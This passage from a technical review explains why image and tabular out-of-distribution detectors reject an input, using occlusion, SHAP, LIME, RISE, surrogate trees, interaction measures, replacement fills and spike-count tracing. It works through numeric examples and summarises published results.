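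Suppose a grey patch adds 4 to the score wherever it is placed. Replacing the ink then removes the ink's 3 and adds 4, so occlusion, LIME and SHAP all give the ink an attribution of −1, as though it had made the photograph look more normal. The ranking of the regions may still be right, because every region loses the same 4, but the signs are wrong. With SHAP, you can check for this quickly because the attributions always add up to s(x) minus the score of the fully replaced image. If the photograph scores 12 and a plain grey image scores 50, the attributions must add up to −38.

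In RISE, random variation in how often each pixel is visible can hide the effect of the ink. Suppose the masked copies score 43 on average when the ink is visible and 40 when it is hidden, and half of the masks show it. An ink pixel then gets 43 and any other pixel about 41.5, a difference of only 1.5. Many implementations divide by the expected number of masks that show a pixel instead of the actual number. With 1,000 masks, the expected number is 500, but one ordinary pixel may be visible in 510 and another in 490. They then get 42.3 and 40.7, a larger gap than the ink produces. Subtracting the average score from every output before combining them removes most of this error. A class probability rarely causes the same trouble, because it tends to be close to zero for heavily masked images.

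LIME's weights help here because they reduce the influence of heavily changed copies. But if the system returns only decisions, it may reject all of those copies, and querying them then gives no information about the regions. In that case, it is better to replace only a few regions in each copy.

### Fitting a simple model to accept-or-reject decisions

*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) describes a method for systems that return only a decision. The method draws samples from the neighbourhood of a rejected input, submits them to the system, and labels each one as rejected or accepted. It then fits a simple classifier, such as a linear model or a small decision tree, to those labels. The explanation can be the importance of each feature in the simple model, or a counterfactual, here the smallest change to the input that would make the simple model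 accept it. Because the search runs on the simple model, one has to submit the changed input to the real system to check whether it is accepted there too.

For their experiments, they built a reject option from conformal prediction, which compares a new input with labelled calibration examples. For each possible label, it subtracts that label's probability from the highest probability of any other label. The label's p-value is the number of calibration examples whose difference, computed for their true label, is at least as large, divided by the number of calibration examples plus one. The input's credibility is the largest of these p-values. The system rejects the input if its credibility is too low, so the rejection score is 1 minus the credibility.

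For example, an input with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has differences of −0.10 and +0.10. If 4 of 99 calibration examples reach −0.10 and 3 reach +0.10, the p-values are 0.04 and 0.03, and the rejection score is 0.96. Like other scores based on class probabilities, this one can miss an input far from all the training data. If one class gets a probability near 100%, the difference is close to −1, nearly every calibration example reaches that value, and the system accepts the input. The sampling method would work with any detector, but this reject option mainly catches ambiguous inputs, so the published results may not apply to inputs far from the training data.

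Artelt and colleagues used four medical and chemical datasets: 178 wines, 569 breast tumours, 118 patients examined for liver fibrosis, and more than 50,000 pregnancies screened for disorders such as trisomy 21. They used three classifiers on each dataset, with decision trees as the simple model. To create rejections with a known cause, they added random noise to 30% of the features in the test data and explained the inputs that the system rejected because of it. Each cell below gives the share of noisy features that the explanation named, first for feature importance and then for the counterfactual.

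| Data | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13 features) | 0.53 / 0.28 | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.39 |
| Breast tumours (30) | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.39 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Fibrosis (12) | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.38 |
| Trisomy 21 (18) | 0.56 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.58 / 0.50 |

These figures are low partly because Artelt and colleagues optimised the explanations to be short. If noise altered four features and the counterfactual changes one, it can recover at most a quarter of them. In a separate run on data without added noise, the counterfactuals changed between 0.52 and 1.43 features on average. Noise in a feature also may not have contributed to the rejection.

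Comparing the figures with chance is more informative. In the run without noise, the importance explanations for nearest neighbours included an average of 5.12 of the 30 tumour features. Picking that many at random would recover about 17% of the noisy features, so the method's 50% is well above chance. On the fibrosis data, the explanations included an average of 5.21 of the 12 features. Chance would therefore give about 43%, but the method recovered only 30%. The comparison is rough because explanations may have a different length when there is noise.

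In the noise test, the local tree also rejected the original input in only 40% of cases, which may explain the fibrosis result. Its feature importances mostly described a rule that did not match the system's decision. Agreement on the original input does not guarantee a good explanation, though. For the random forest on breast tumours, agreement was 100%, but the explanations still recovered only 18% of the noisy features. A tree that rejects everything always agrees on a rejected input without using any feature. That may have happened here, since in the run without noise the trees used 1.07 features on average and the counterfactuals changed 0.52, so some changed none. Anyone using this method should check that the neighbourhood contains both accepted and rejected samples, and that the tree classifies both kinds correctly on samples not used to fit it.

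Artelt and colleagues note that they measured only computational properties, and that they would need a user study to find out whether such explanations help people.

### Later ways of explaining a reject option

A year later, *I do not know! but why?* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2023) extended the local models to give several kinds of example, including semifactuals, and tested them on six datasets. A semifactual describes a change that would not have altered the decision, for example "even if you had cropped out the ruler, the system would still have rejected the photograph".

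Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, compute semifactuals without a local model because a local approximation may not capture the system's behaviour. They search for a large change to a few features that leaves the input rejected without lowering its certainty. The search uses the downhill simplex method, which needs only function values, not derivatives. To get several different explanations, they penalise features that earlier ones used. In most of their 12 combinations of data and classifier, nearly all the semifactuals met both conditions, but with naive Bayes only 40% did so on the fibrosis data and 49% on the trisomy data. Semifactuals show a user which repairs would not get the input accepted. Artelt and Hammer point out that semifactuals can also give the false impression that nothing would change the decision, so it seems wise to show one only alongside a change that would.

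*L2loRe* (Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti) builds the explanation into the reject option. The system looks for the nearest input with a different label, rejects the original if the distance is below a threshold, and presents that neighbour as the reason. In preliminary tests on 200 samples from Compas, a dataset about reoffending, accuracy on the accepted cases rose from 72% to 82.7%, but the system rejected 59.5% of all cases. Like the conformal reject option, this rule is designed to reject ambiguous inputs and can accept inputs far from the training data.

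Explaining a linear model's rejection doesn't require sampling. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) finds the smallest set of features that guarantees a rejection whatever values the other features take. Suppose a model computes 4x₁ − 4x₂ + x₃ − 0.5, with every feature between 0 and 1, and rejects inputs whose result lies between −1 and 1. The input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 0. If x₁ and x₂ stay fixed, the result can only range from −0.5 to 0.5, so the model rejects the input for any x₃. No single feature gives that guarantee, so x₁ and x₂ form the smallest explanation. The calculation requires the model's weights, so it doesn't work on a black box.

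Fernandes and Rocha compared their method with Anchors, which samples changed copies of an input to find a short if-then rule that holds for at least 95% of them. On handwritten 3s and 8s, their method took 0.17 seconds per image, and its guaranteed sets for rejected images contained 533 of the 784 pixels on average. Anchors took about 300 seconds per image and returned rules with no pixels. These averages cover only three rejected digits, but an empty rule fails in the same way as a tree that rejects everything. A set of 533 pixels is correct but hard to read, which suggests that such guarantees are more useful for tables with a few dozen columns than for images.

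### SHAP on detectors for medical records

The reject options above respond to uncertainty between classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) proposes using SHAP on detectors that model the training data itself. Its main dataset covers 15,753 intensive-care patients in Amsterdam, with 56 selected features such as heart rate, temperature and blood values.

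They describe a test of whether SHAP finds a known cause. One splits the patients by a single feature, such as heart rate, and trains the detector on only one group. The detector then scores patients from the other group, SHAP ranks the features behind each score, and one adds up the importance of heart rate across these patients. In a second, qualitative check, clinicians look at the highest-scoring patients and judge whether the top-ranked features make medical sense.

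Zadorozhny and colleagues publish no results of the splitting test for any of their six detectors, so the paper offers a protocol for SHAP but no evidence that it recovers the right feature. Its comparison of the detectors covers detection and speed:

- A normalizing flow, which learns to transform the data into a normal distribution, detected COVID-19 patients with an AUROC above 90%.
- An autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis scored above 70% on the same task. The first two compress each record and measure how badly they reconstruct it.
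- The plain autoencoder and the principal component model were almost 30 times faster than the other detectors, both in scoring and in computing SHAP values.
- A Gaussian process model was the only detector whose AUROC did not rise steadily for patients further from discharge. The sixth detector, the local outlier factor, compares how densely packed a patient's neighbourhood is with those of its neighbours.

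The detector that did best in most of these tests was therefore also one of the slow ones when it came to explaining a rejection. This matters in intensive care, where a doctor may want the reason at the same time as the alarm.

The splitting test can count a correct SHAP explanation as a failure when features are correlated. For example, patients with a fast heart rate often breathe faster too, and the detector may respond to either. If it responds to the breathing rate, SHAP would be correct to attribute the score to that feature, but the test would still count this as a failure. Zadorozhny and colleagues list the spread of importance across correlated features among the open problems. In an extreme case from their own data, the detectors gave higher scores to ventilated patients, although no feature directly records whether a patient is on a ventilator. An attribution can include only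 the features that the detector receives, such as oxygen flow, so a clinician has to infer the ventilator from them.

### Two artifacts, either of which is enough

In the earlier photograph with both ink and a ruler, each artifact adds 3 to a normal score of 9, and the threshold is 10.

| Ink | Ruler | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 15 | Rejected (1) |
| Visible | Replaced | 12 | Rejected (1) |
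| Replaced | Visible | 12 | Rejected (1) |
| Replaced | Replaced | 9 | Accepted (0) |

If the output is the decision, occlusion gives both artifacts an attribution of 1 − 1 = 0, because the input is still rejected when only one is replaced. A user would conclude that neither matters. SHAP starts with both the ink and the ruler replaced. Whichever is restored first changes the decision from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each an attribution of one half.

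LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the copies. If all four copies count equally, both coefficients are also one half. If the original has a weight of 1, each copy with one replacement 0.5, and the copy with two replacements 0.1, both coefficients fall to 0.2, because the copy with two replacements is the only one accepted and it has little influence on the fit.

If the output is the score, occlusion gives each artifact 3 instead of 0, but only because this score is a sum. Some detectors use the score of the image's most unusual patch. If the ink and the ruler both score 12 with such a detector, replacing either one leaves the maximum at 12, so occlusion again gives both 0.

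Giving each artifact one half is better than giving each zero, but it can still mislead. Suppose the artifacts are fainter and add only 0.8 each, for a total score of 10.6. Replacing either one lowers the score to 9.8, and the system accepts the photograph. Whichever artifact is restored first leaves the decision at 0, and restoring the other changes it to 1, so SHAP again gives each one half. These are the same Shapley values as for the strong artifacts, even though a user had to remove both of those and now has to remove only one.

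The interaction between the two artifacts separates these cases. Writing v for the output, it is

I(ink, ruler) = v(both) − v(ink only) − v(ruler only) + v(neither)

| | Occlusion, each | SHAP, each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either artifact alone causes rejection | 0 | ½ | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Only both together cause rejection | 1 | ½ | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 |

A negative interaction means that the artifacts duplicate each other's effect, and a positive one means that they need each other.

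Cheng, Jiang and Li (2025), in *A Unified Interpretation of Training-Time Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply the general form of this measure to image classifiers. For any set S of regions,

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_T)

where x_T is the image with only the regions in T visible. The order of an interaction is the number of regions in S. Adding up the interactions of all sets, including the empty one, restores the output for the whole image, and a region's Shapley value is what it gets when every interaction is divided equally among its members. For the strong artifacts, the ink has an effect of 1 on its own and half of the −1 it shares with the ruler, which makes one half.

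Cheng and colleagues used the classifier's confidence in a class as v and compared ordinary networks with networks trained by four methods that improve OOD detection. All four methods increased the relative strength of interactions among more than three quarters of the regions and weakened those among fewer than a quarter. To test whether the large interactions matter, they trained networks with a penalty on them. On a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 as ID data, the average AUROC fell from 88.48% to 73.07% and the FPR95 rose from 62.03% to 91.45%. Penalising the small interactions instead left the AUROC at 89.53%. The pattern also held for two other networks and for CIFAR-100, although there the penalty on small interactions sometimes did some harm too. This is fairly strong evidence that detection relies on large combinations of regions, but the penalty might also weaken the classifier in general,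 which would account for part of the drop.

They also found that near OOD images produce interactions much more similar to those of ID images than far OOD images do, which fits with near OOD images being harder to detect.

These results concern the classifier's confidence, but one can substitute the rejection score s(x) for v. If a score depends on a pattern that requires eight regions together, replacing any one of them destroys the whole pattern. Occlusion then assigns the full effect to each region, so its attributions add up to eight times the actual effect, while SHAP assigns each region an eighth of it. A diffuse heatmap can therefore accurately describe a detector that responds to a large pattern, and it would be a mistake to look for a single region that caused the rejection.

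Computing every interaction among n regions takes 2ⁿ queries, which is 1,024 for 10 regions and more than a million for 20. Replacing regions only singly and in pairs, while leaving the rest of the image intact, takes just 211 queries for 20 regions. This is enough to find any two artifacts that duplicate each other, but not groups of three.

### Region size, query budget and repeat runs

Regions that are too small create the duplication problem artificially. If a line of ink crosses five grid squares, replacing one square leaves most of the ink, and the system may still reject every copy. Regions that are too large combine the ink with the edge of the lesion. It is sensible to start with 20 to 50 superpixels and subdivide only those with large attributions. In a table, it is better to replace strongly correlated columns together, since replacing only one creates a combination that no patient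 would have.

Occlusion is a good first step because it takes the least compute. If replacing one region gets the input accepted, and the same region has little effect on accepted inputs, a more elaborate method may be unnecessary. If no single region changes the decision, the next step is to try pairs of regions or SHAP. RISE makes most sense when there is no good way to divide the image into regions in advance.

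The number of queries for a sampling method should depend on the precision required. If the ink's contribution varies between random orders with a standard deviation of 2, averaging over 20 orders gives a standard error of about 0.45, and 100 orders give 0.2. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 orders, which with 50 regions means 19,602 queries, or about 16 minutes at 20 images per second. With a standard error of 0.45, we can conclude that ink with an attribution of 3 matters, but not that it matters more than a ruler with an attribution of 2.8.

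RISE, LIME, SHAP and the local trees all involve random choices, so one should run them several times with different seeds and report the range for each region. If the ink and the ruler swap ranks between runs, the explanation should present them as tied. Occlusion returns the same numbers every time, so the equivalent check is to shift the grid by half a square. Agreement between runs shows only that there were enough samples. It can't reveal errors caused by the grey patches, because every run uses the same grey.

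## Choosing what to put in place of a removed region

Removing a region means putting something else in its place, and the score depends on the replacement as well as the removal. This affects even class scores. Agarwal and Nguyen, in work described below, explained a classifier's output for a photograph of a freight car, which it recognised with a probability of 0.832. When grey patches covered parts of the background and left the car in view, the probability fell to 0.003. The effect on a rejection score is more direct, because the grey itself is OOD.

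In an invented example, a photograph of a mole with ink beside it scores 12, above the detector's threshold of 8. Covering the ink with grey raises the score to 13, so the ink's attribution is 12 − 13 = −1. Filling the same area with plausible skin lowers the score to 5, so the detector accepts the photograph and the ink's attribution is 12 − 5 = 7. If 5 is the score without ink, the grey patch added 8 to the score, slightly more than the 7 added by the ink.

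Real detectors react to grey patches. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, pasted grey squares onto chest X-rays to make OOD test images. The Mahalanobis score detected larger squares more easily, and it worked better in early layers than in the last hidden layer, where most people measure it. Filling a region with grey can therefore ruin the explanation of an early-layer detector but have little effect on that of a last-layer one. It also penalises large superpixels more than small ones. Using another colour may change the result, because Anthony and colleagues found that detection depends on how close an artifact's colour is to the lesion's. They digitally recoloured the colour charts in their photographs to rule out other differences between the images as the cause.

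### What a model's reaction to masked inputs means

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, a study of text classifiers, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) respond to the common objection that a drop in confidence after masking could come from either the lost information or the strangeness of the masked input. They argue that for a single trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change.

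Hase and colleagues object to replacements that create inputs unlike the training data, because readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from that data. A model has learned nothing about kinds of input it never saw, so its output for them depends partly on chance factors such as its random initial weights. They call explanations based on such outputs "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey a different kind of information from what people expect. For example, if a classifier learned the sentiment of single words, masking the word leaves only a mask symbol that never occurred in training. Every explanation then depends on an output that the data did not determine.

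This applies only partly to rejection scores. A photograph with a grey patch should get a high score, because the patch is unfamiliar. But how much the score rises may still depend on the initial weights, and the size of the rise determines whether the ink's attribution is positive or negative.

In their experiments, Hase and colleagues trained language models with ten random seeds on each of two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and measured the loss of accuracy. They compared five replacements:

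- blocking the model's attention to the removed words
- using a mask symbol
- deleting the words
- setting their numerical representations to zero
- averaging the predictions over words proposed by another language model

The first two worked best. Averaging over proposed words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it is the closest equivalent to a realistic fill in an image. This may be because the new words have their own meanings and can change the correct answer. Accuracy would then fall even if the text looked natural, so this result is weak evidence against realistic fills.

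One remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. Each training batch includes every text twice, once intact and once with most of its words removed, under the same label. This improved robustness to missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacements, but reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

The remedy is less suitable for explaining rejections. If we trained a classifier on images with grey patches and recomputed its centroids and threshold, the new detector might accept a photograph with a real grey sticker on the skin. It would also differ from the detector that rejected the original photograph.

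### Weighting copies by how familiar they look

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* leaves the classifier unchanged and gives less weight to unfamiliar copies. A separately trained network measures the similarity m between an image's features and the closest class. The inlier score of a masked copy x′ is

w(x′) = (m(x′) − m(grey)) / (m(original) − m(grey))

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The original therefore gets 1 and an entirely grey image gets 0. RISE, occlusion and LIME then use the class probability multiplied by w.

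The paper tested the resulting maps by deleting the most important pixels first and measuring the area under the class-probability curve, where a smaller area is better. ImageNet and VOC are collections of photographs.

| Data and classifier | RISE | Weighted RISE | Occlusion | Weighted occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.152 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
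| VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.183 | 0.251 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.159 |

Weighting made the result worse in five of the eight comparisons. The paper also multiplies the deletion measure by w, and the weighted methods always do better on that version. This is not very convincing, because the method and the test then share the same correction.

The benefit was clearest for the roughly 7.4% of images where RISE produced almost the same map whatever the picture showed. Among those images, the share of maps that peaked inside the labelled object rose from 53% to 93% for ResNet-50 on VOC. There are no numerical results for LIME, but 39 participants preferred the weighted maps for all three methods, with the smallest advantage for LIME. They saw only pictures where the two maps visibly differed. Training the extra network on four GPUs took 68 minutes for VOC and 144 hours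 for ImageNet.

For a rejection score, this remedy becomes circular if w comes from the detector being explained. It also assumes that the original is an ideal example of an ID image, which is false for a rejected input. Suppose the original photograph scores 12 and a fully grey image scores 50, and we define w as (50 − score)/(50 − 12), capped at 1. A copy that scores 40 has w = 0.26, so its weighted score is about 10.5. Occlusion would give the replaced region an attribution of +1.5, even though replacing it raised the score by 28. A copy that scores 5 gets the same weight as the original because we cap w at 1.

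Using w only as a sample weight in LIME avoids multiplying the score by w, but the weights still favour copies with low scores, so the score being explained influences how much each copy counts. A separate detector would reduce this circularity unless it shared the first one's errors. It would also have to judge whether the replacement looks natural, not whether the whole image does. If a photograph contains both ink and a ruler, the ruler keeps the image OOD even after a perfect fill over the ink.

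### Comparing the replacements

| Replacement | What it assumes | False result it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour or noise | The patch has no effect of its own | The patch raises the score, so the artifact seems harmless |
| Blur | Blurring erases what the detector responds to | The artifact partly survives and gets too little attribution |
| Samples from training data | Content that is normal elsewhere is normal here | Seams or impossible combinations raise the score |
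| Inpainting | The generator adds only ordinary content and changes only the masked area | A new object raises the score, or a repair elsewhere lowers it |
| Diffusion-based changes to the whole image | Regions change independently of one another | A harmless region gets credit because it changed along with the artifact |

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) compared four fills on 1,000 photographs of birds. A classifier recognised 92.3% of the originals. Filling the area inside the bird's outline reduced this to 26.4% with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting (generated content that continues the surroundings) and 4.4% with noise. Noise removed the most evidence of the bird but is also one of the least natural fills, so this ranking doesn't carry over to rejection scores. Blur, grey and noise also left the bird's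 shape visible. A mask somewhat larger than the artifact, with a simpler outline, avoids this.

The choice of fill can reverse the conclusion about whether a region matters. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) altered seals in drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska, and checked whether a network still detected them. A solid mask eliminated the detection in 97% of cases, noise in 80% and blur in only 21%. Someone who tried only blur might conclude that the seal's body hardly matters. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such edits can make an image out-of-distribution, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the missing evidence from the effect of the edit.

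Replacements sampled from the training data look more natural, but mixing them with the input creates examples that don't come from the training distribution, as Li and Ting (2025) point out in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*. In a table, this is the earlier problem of replacing only one of several correlated columns. In a photograph, skin taken from another patient may not match the tone of the skin around it.

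Copying pixels from the same image avoids the difference in tone. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) did this by hand for 478 images. They removed rulers from skin photographs and annotations from breast ultrasound scans, then smoothed the edges. They decided against a generative model because it might introduce a new artifact or change the correct diagnosis. Their method assumes that the copied pixels are normal, and it takes too much work for routine use.

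They also found that an artifact can make a classifier more confident. Removing a ruler may therefore raise the rejection score of a detector based on softmax probability, even if the fill is perfect. In that case the negative attribution is correct, and the ruler did not cause the rejection.

### Inpainting and its side effects

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to replace seals with ice or water. In 36 of 44 images (82%), a seal-finding network then found no seals. The other results show how much depends on the generator:

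- When asked to replace seals with boats, it produced a plausible boat in only 20 of 44 images, and the network still labelled 10 of those boats as seals.
- Two visually similar fills gave opposite results. One produced no detection, while the other produced a detection with a confidence of 0.45, just above the limit of 0.40.
- Removing one seal sometimes raised the network's confidence in another seal in the same image.

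The main experiments used a single random seed, so the 82% doesn't show how much the result would vary between fills. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also warn that results depend on the mask's exact boundary and the generator's settings.

They argue that inpainting keeps the edited images in-distribution, and *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) repeats the claim. But they judged realism by eye rather than measuring an OOD score. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* objects that generated images may look plausible and still be OOD. This matters more for rejection, because a detector can respond to fine texture that people don't notice.

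A realistic fill can produce an out-of-distribution image. If every training photograph contains a lesion, replacing the lesion with healthy skin gives an image unlike any of them. A rise in the rejection score would then reflect the missing lesion and would not show that the lesion had made the original look normal.

Generators also use what surrounds the mask. When Agarwal and Nguyen had an inpainter fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. If a mask covers only part of an ink mark, the generator may similarly continue the ink into the gap, making the ink seem to have no effect.

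The opposite error occurs when a generator repairs parts outside the mask. In the earlier photograph with ink and a ruler, each artifact adds 3 to a normal score of 9. Replacing only the ink should lower the score from 15 to 12. If the generator also removes the ruler, the score falls to 9 and the ink gets an attribution of 6 instead of 3. Copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask before querying the detector prevents this.

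### Methods that don't mask a region

Li and Ting avoid replacements altogether. Their method, DFAX, estimates how common the input's value of a feature is among training examples that the classifier assigns to the predicted class, and subtracts how common it is among all the others:

I(k) = p(xₖ | predicted class) − p(xₖ | all other classes)

Here p is a density estimated from the unmodified data. DFAX came first or second on nine of the ten datasets used to test class explanations, and it needs no new queries to the classifier.

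DFAX assumes that the input comes from the same distribution as the training data. If a photograph contains a shade of blue that never occurs in training, both densities for that shade are close to 0. The blue then gets an attribution of about 0, even if it caused the rejection, while a lesion diameter with densities of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 0.4. So DFAX would attribute the result to an ordinary feature and miss the unfamiliar one. Ranking features by how rare their values are in the whole training set would find the blue, but it would miss unusual combinations of common values.

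*A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) describes a method that replaces absent features with nearby values that make the anomaly score as low as possible. For the earlier pair of features with correlation 0.8 and deviations of 3 and 1, the lowest squared distance is 9 when only feature 1 is kept, 1 when only feature 2 is kept, and 14.44 when both are kept. The Shapley values are then 11.22 and 3.22, compared with 18.33 and −3.89 when absent features take their means. The negative share disappears because feature 2, when absent, no longer takes a value that conflicts with feature 1. With images, the search may find pixel values that lower the score without resembling anything real, which would exaggerate the region's contribution.

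FreeMCG, from Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, makes many slightly different versions of the whole image. It adds random noise to each copy and removes it with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. It then measures which pixels vary together with the classifier's outputs. For a rejection score, the corresponding calculation for pixel p over K copies is

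A(p) = (1/K) Σₖ (xₖ(p) − x̄(p)) (s(xₖ) − s̄)

where x̄ and s̄ are averages over the copies. Suppose the darkness of an ink pixel in four copies is 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the scores are 12, 10, 7 and 5. The pixel's attribution is 0.85. If a ruler pixel fades by the same amounts in the same copies, it also gets 0.85, even if the detector ignores rulers.

The derivation assumes that the copies lie close together within the set of realistic images and that this set is nearly flat around the input. A rejected photograph may lie well outside the set. A diffusion model trained only on clean skin may then remove every artifact at once. One trained on a wider collection may reproduce the ink in every copy, so the ink pixels hardly vary and their attribution is close to 0. Kim and colleagues tested FreeMCG on class predictions for ordinary photographs and chest X-rays. When they used it to change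 images so that a classifier would assign them a chosen new class, it succeeded in 51.5% of cases, compared with 61.7% and 85.8% for two methods that use the classifier's gradients.

### A working rule

Since every replacement can mislead, it is best to try several and to apply each one to an unaffected region as a control. The control region should have the same size and shape as the masked one and similar surroundings. The artifact's attribution is then the score with the fill on the control region minus the score with the fill on the artifact. In the invented photograph, which scores 12 against a threshold of 8, the results might be:

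| Fill | Score with ink filled | Score with plain skin filled | Ink's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 13 | 20 | 7 |
| Blur | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Skin copied from nearby | 6 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Inpainting | 5 | 12 | 7 |

In the control, a grey fill raises the score by 8 even on plain skin, which accounts for the misleading 13. Blur gives a much lower attribution than the other fills. If the ink is still visible in the blurred copy, that probably explains the difference.

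Subtracting the control works only if the effects of the ink and the fill are additive. For example, if a detector uses the score of the most unusual patch, and grey scores 13 while ink scores 12, filling either region with grey gives a score of 13, so the ink's attribution is 0. A fill that leaves the control score almost unchanged is therefore more trustworthy than one that needs a large correction. For inpainting, repeating both measurements with several seeds and at several control positions also helps.

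When different fills give different results, the explanation should report them all, not only the preferred one. Here it could read: "Replacing the ink with matching skin got the photograph accepted. Replacing it with grey did not, but grey also raised the score on plain skin. Blurring lowered the score only to 10, with some ink still visible." If the controls and the edited images don't explain why the results differ, the ink's contribution remains uncertain, and it would be wrong to choose the fill that gives the expected answer.

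## Tracing a rejection back through the network's activations

Someone with access to the network's weights can explain a rejection without replacing any part of the image. The method runs the rejected image through the network once, compares its internal activations with those of accepted images, and follows the connections from the unusual neurons back to the pixels. This addresses a problem with splitting a distance, where a dermatologist couldn't tell from a hidden unit's large contribution where to look. Tracing back to the pixels is complicated because each neuron combines many of them, and its activation can be divided among them in several ways.

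### Spike counts and the distance to the predicted class

*A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (Martinez Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to networks that process information as pulses, or spikes. To convert an image into spikes, every pixel emits a spike in each of 50 time steps with a probability proportional to its brightness. A neuron's spike count over the 50 steps plays the same role as an activation in an ordinary network.

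The detector reads the spike counts of the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons in the simplest network:

1. Record the spike counts for 1,000 training images of each class.
2. Group the counts of each class into clusters of similar patterns.
3. Take the median count of every neuron within a cluster. These medians form the cluster's centroid.
4. For a new image, let the network predict a class and measure the distance to each centroid of that class. The smallest distance is the rejection score.
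5. Reject the image if the score exceeds the threshold for that class, which comes from another 1,000 training images per class.

The distance is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the counts. With qₙ as the count of neuron n and μₘₙ as its value in centroid m, the score is

s(x) = minₘ Σₙ |qₙ − μₘₙ|

A class can have several centroids. For example, sevens with and without a crossbar might form two clusters. The median keeps unusual training images from distorting a centroid. If a neuron's counts for five images are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 40, the median is 4 but the mean is 11.2.

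Because the spikes are random, the same image gets a slightly different score each time. A pixel that fires on average in half of the time steps typically varies by three or four spikes between runs. For an image near the threshold, it makes sense to repeat the calculation and average both the scores and the maps.

Detection quality varied a lot between datasets. A fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) had an AUROC of 99.14% against letters in computer fonts. Against Omniglot (handwritten characters from 50 alphabets), it reached only 71.56%, compared with 92.70% for maximum softmax probability. A convolutional network raised the Omniglot figure to 97.54%. The journal version, *A novel Out-of-Distribution detection approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (Martinez-Seras, Del Ser and colleagues, 2023), adds colour images and recordings from event cameras, which register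 changes in brightness as spikes. With a spiking version of MNIST as ID data, the AUROC was above 99% against all three OOD datasets. But a convolutional network trained on Japanese characters scored 47.35% against greyscale photographs, slightly below chance. Its FPR95 was 99.27%, which means the system would accept nearly every photograph and there would be hardly any rejections to explain.

### From spike counts to a heatmap

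The attribution method converts the input's spike counts and those of the nearest centroid into pixel values, and then compares the two. A layer's weight matrix W has one row for each neuron and one column for each of its inputs. Multiplying the counts by the transposed matrix Wᵀ sends each neuron's count back along its connections, scaled by their weights. Martinez Seras and colleagues repeat this for every fully connected layer. At the input they set negative values to zero and take the absolute difference. With one hidden layer, the map is

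h = |max(0, Wᵀq) − max(0, Wᵀμ)|

An example network has three input pixels and two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 connects only to pixel 1, neuron 2 connects to pixels 2 and 3, and all the weights are 1. The nearest centroid is (4, 5).

| Input's spike counts | Input traced back | Centroid traced back | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 10) | (4, 10, 10) | (4, 5, 5) | (0, 5, 5) |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 5, 5) | (0, 5, 5) |

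In the first row, neuron 2 fires twice as often as usual, perhaps because of an extra mark. In the second row, it doesn't fire at all, perhaps because a stroke is missing. The maps are identical because the absolute value removes the sign. Without the absolute value, pixels 2 and 3 would get +5 in the first row and −5 in the second, so anyone using the method should keep the signed difference as well.

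Pixels 2 and 3 also get equal blame, even if only one of them changed. If their weights were 3 and 1, pixel 2 would get three times as much blame as pixel 3, regardless of which had changed. In the real network, each pixel connects to 200 neurons, and their combined pattern can distinguish pixels that a single neuron can't. How well it does so depends on the learned weights.

Martinez Seras and colleagues set negative values to zero because a spike count can't be negative, but this can hide a real difference. Suppose neuron 1 also connects to a fourth pixel with a weight of −1, and its count is 9 for the input and 4 for the centroid. Pixel 4 then gets −9 for the input and −4 for the centroid. Both become 0, so the map shows no difference at that pixel. Subtracting before setting negative values to zero would give −5.

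The values in the map don't add up to the rejection score either. In both rows of the table, the L1 distance is 5, but the map totals 10. At the hidden layer, the distance is exactly the sum of the neurons' absolute differences, so the mismatch arises in the backward step.

### The backward step and the gradient

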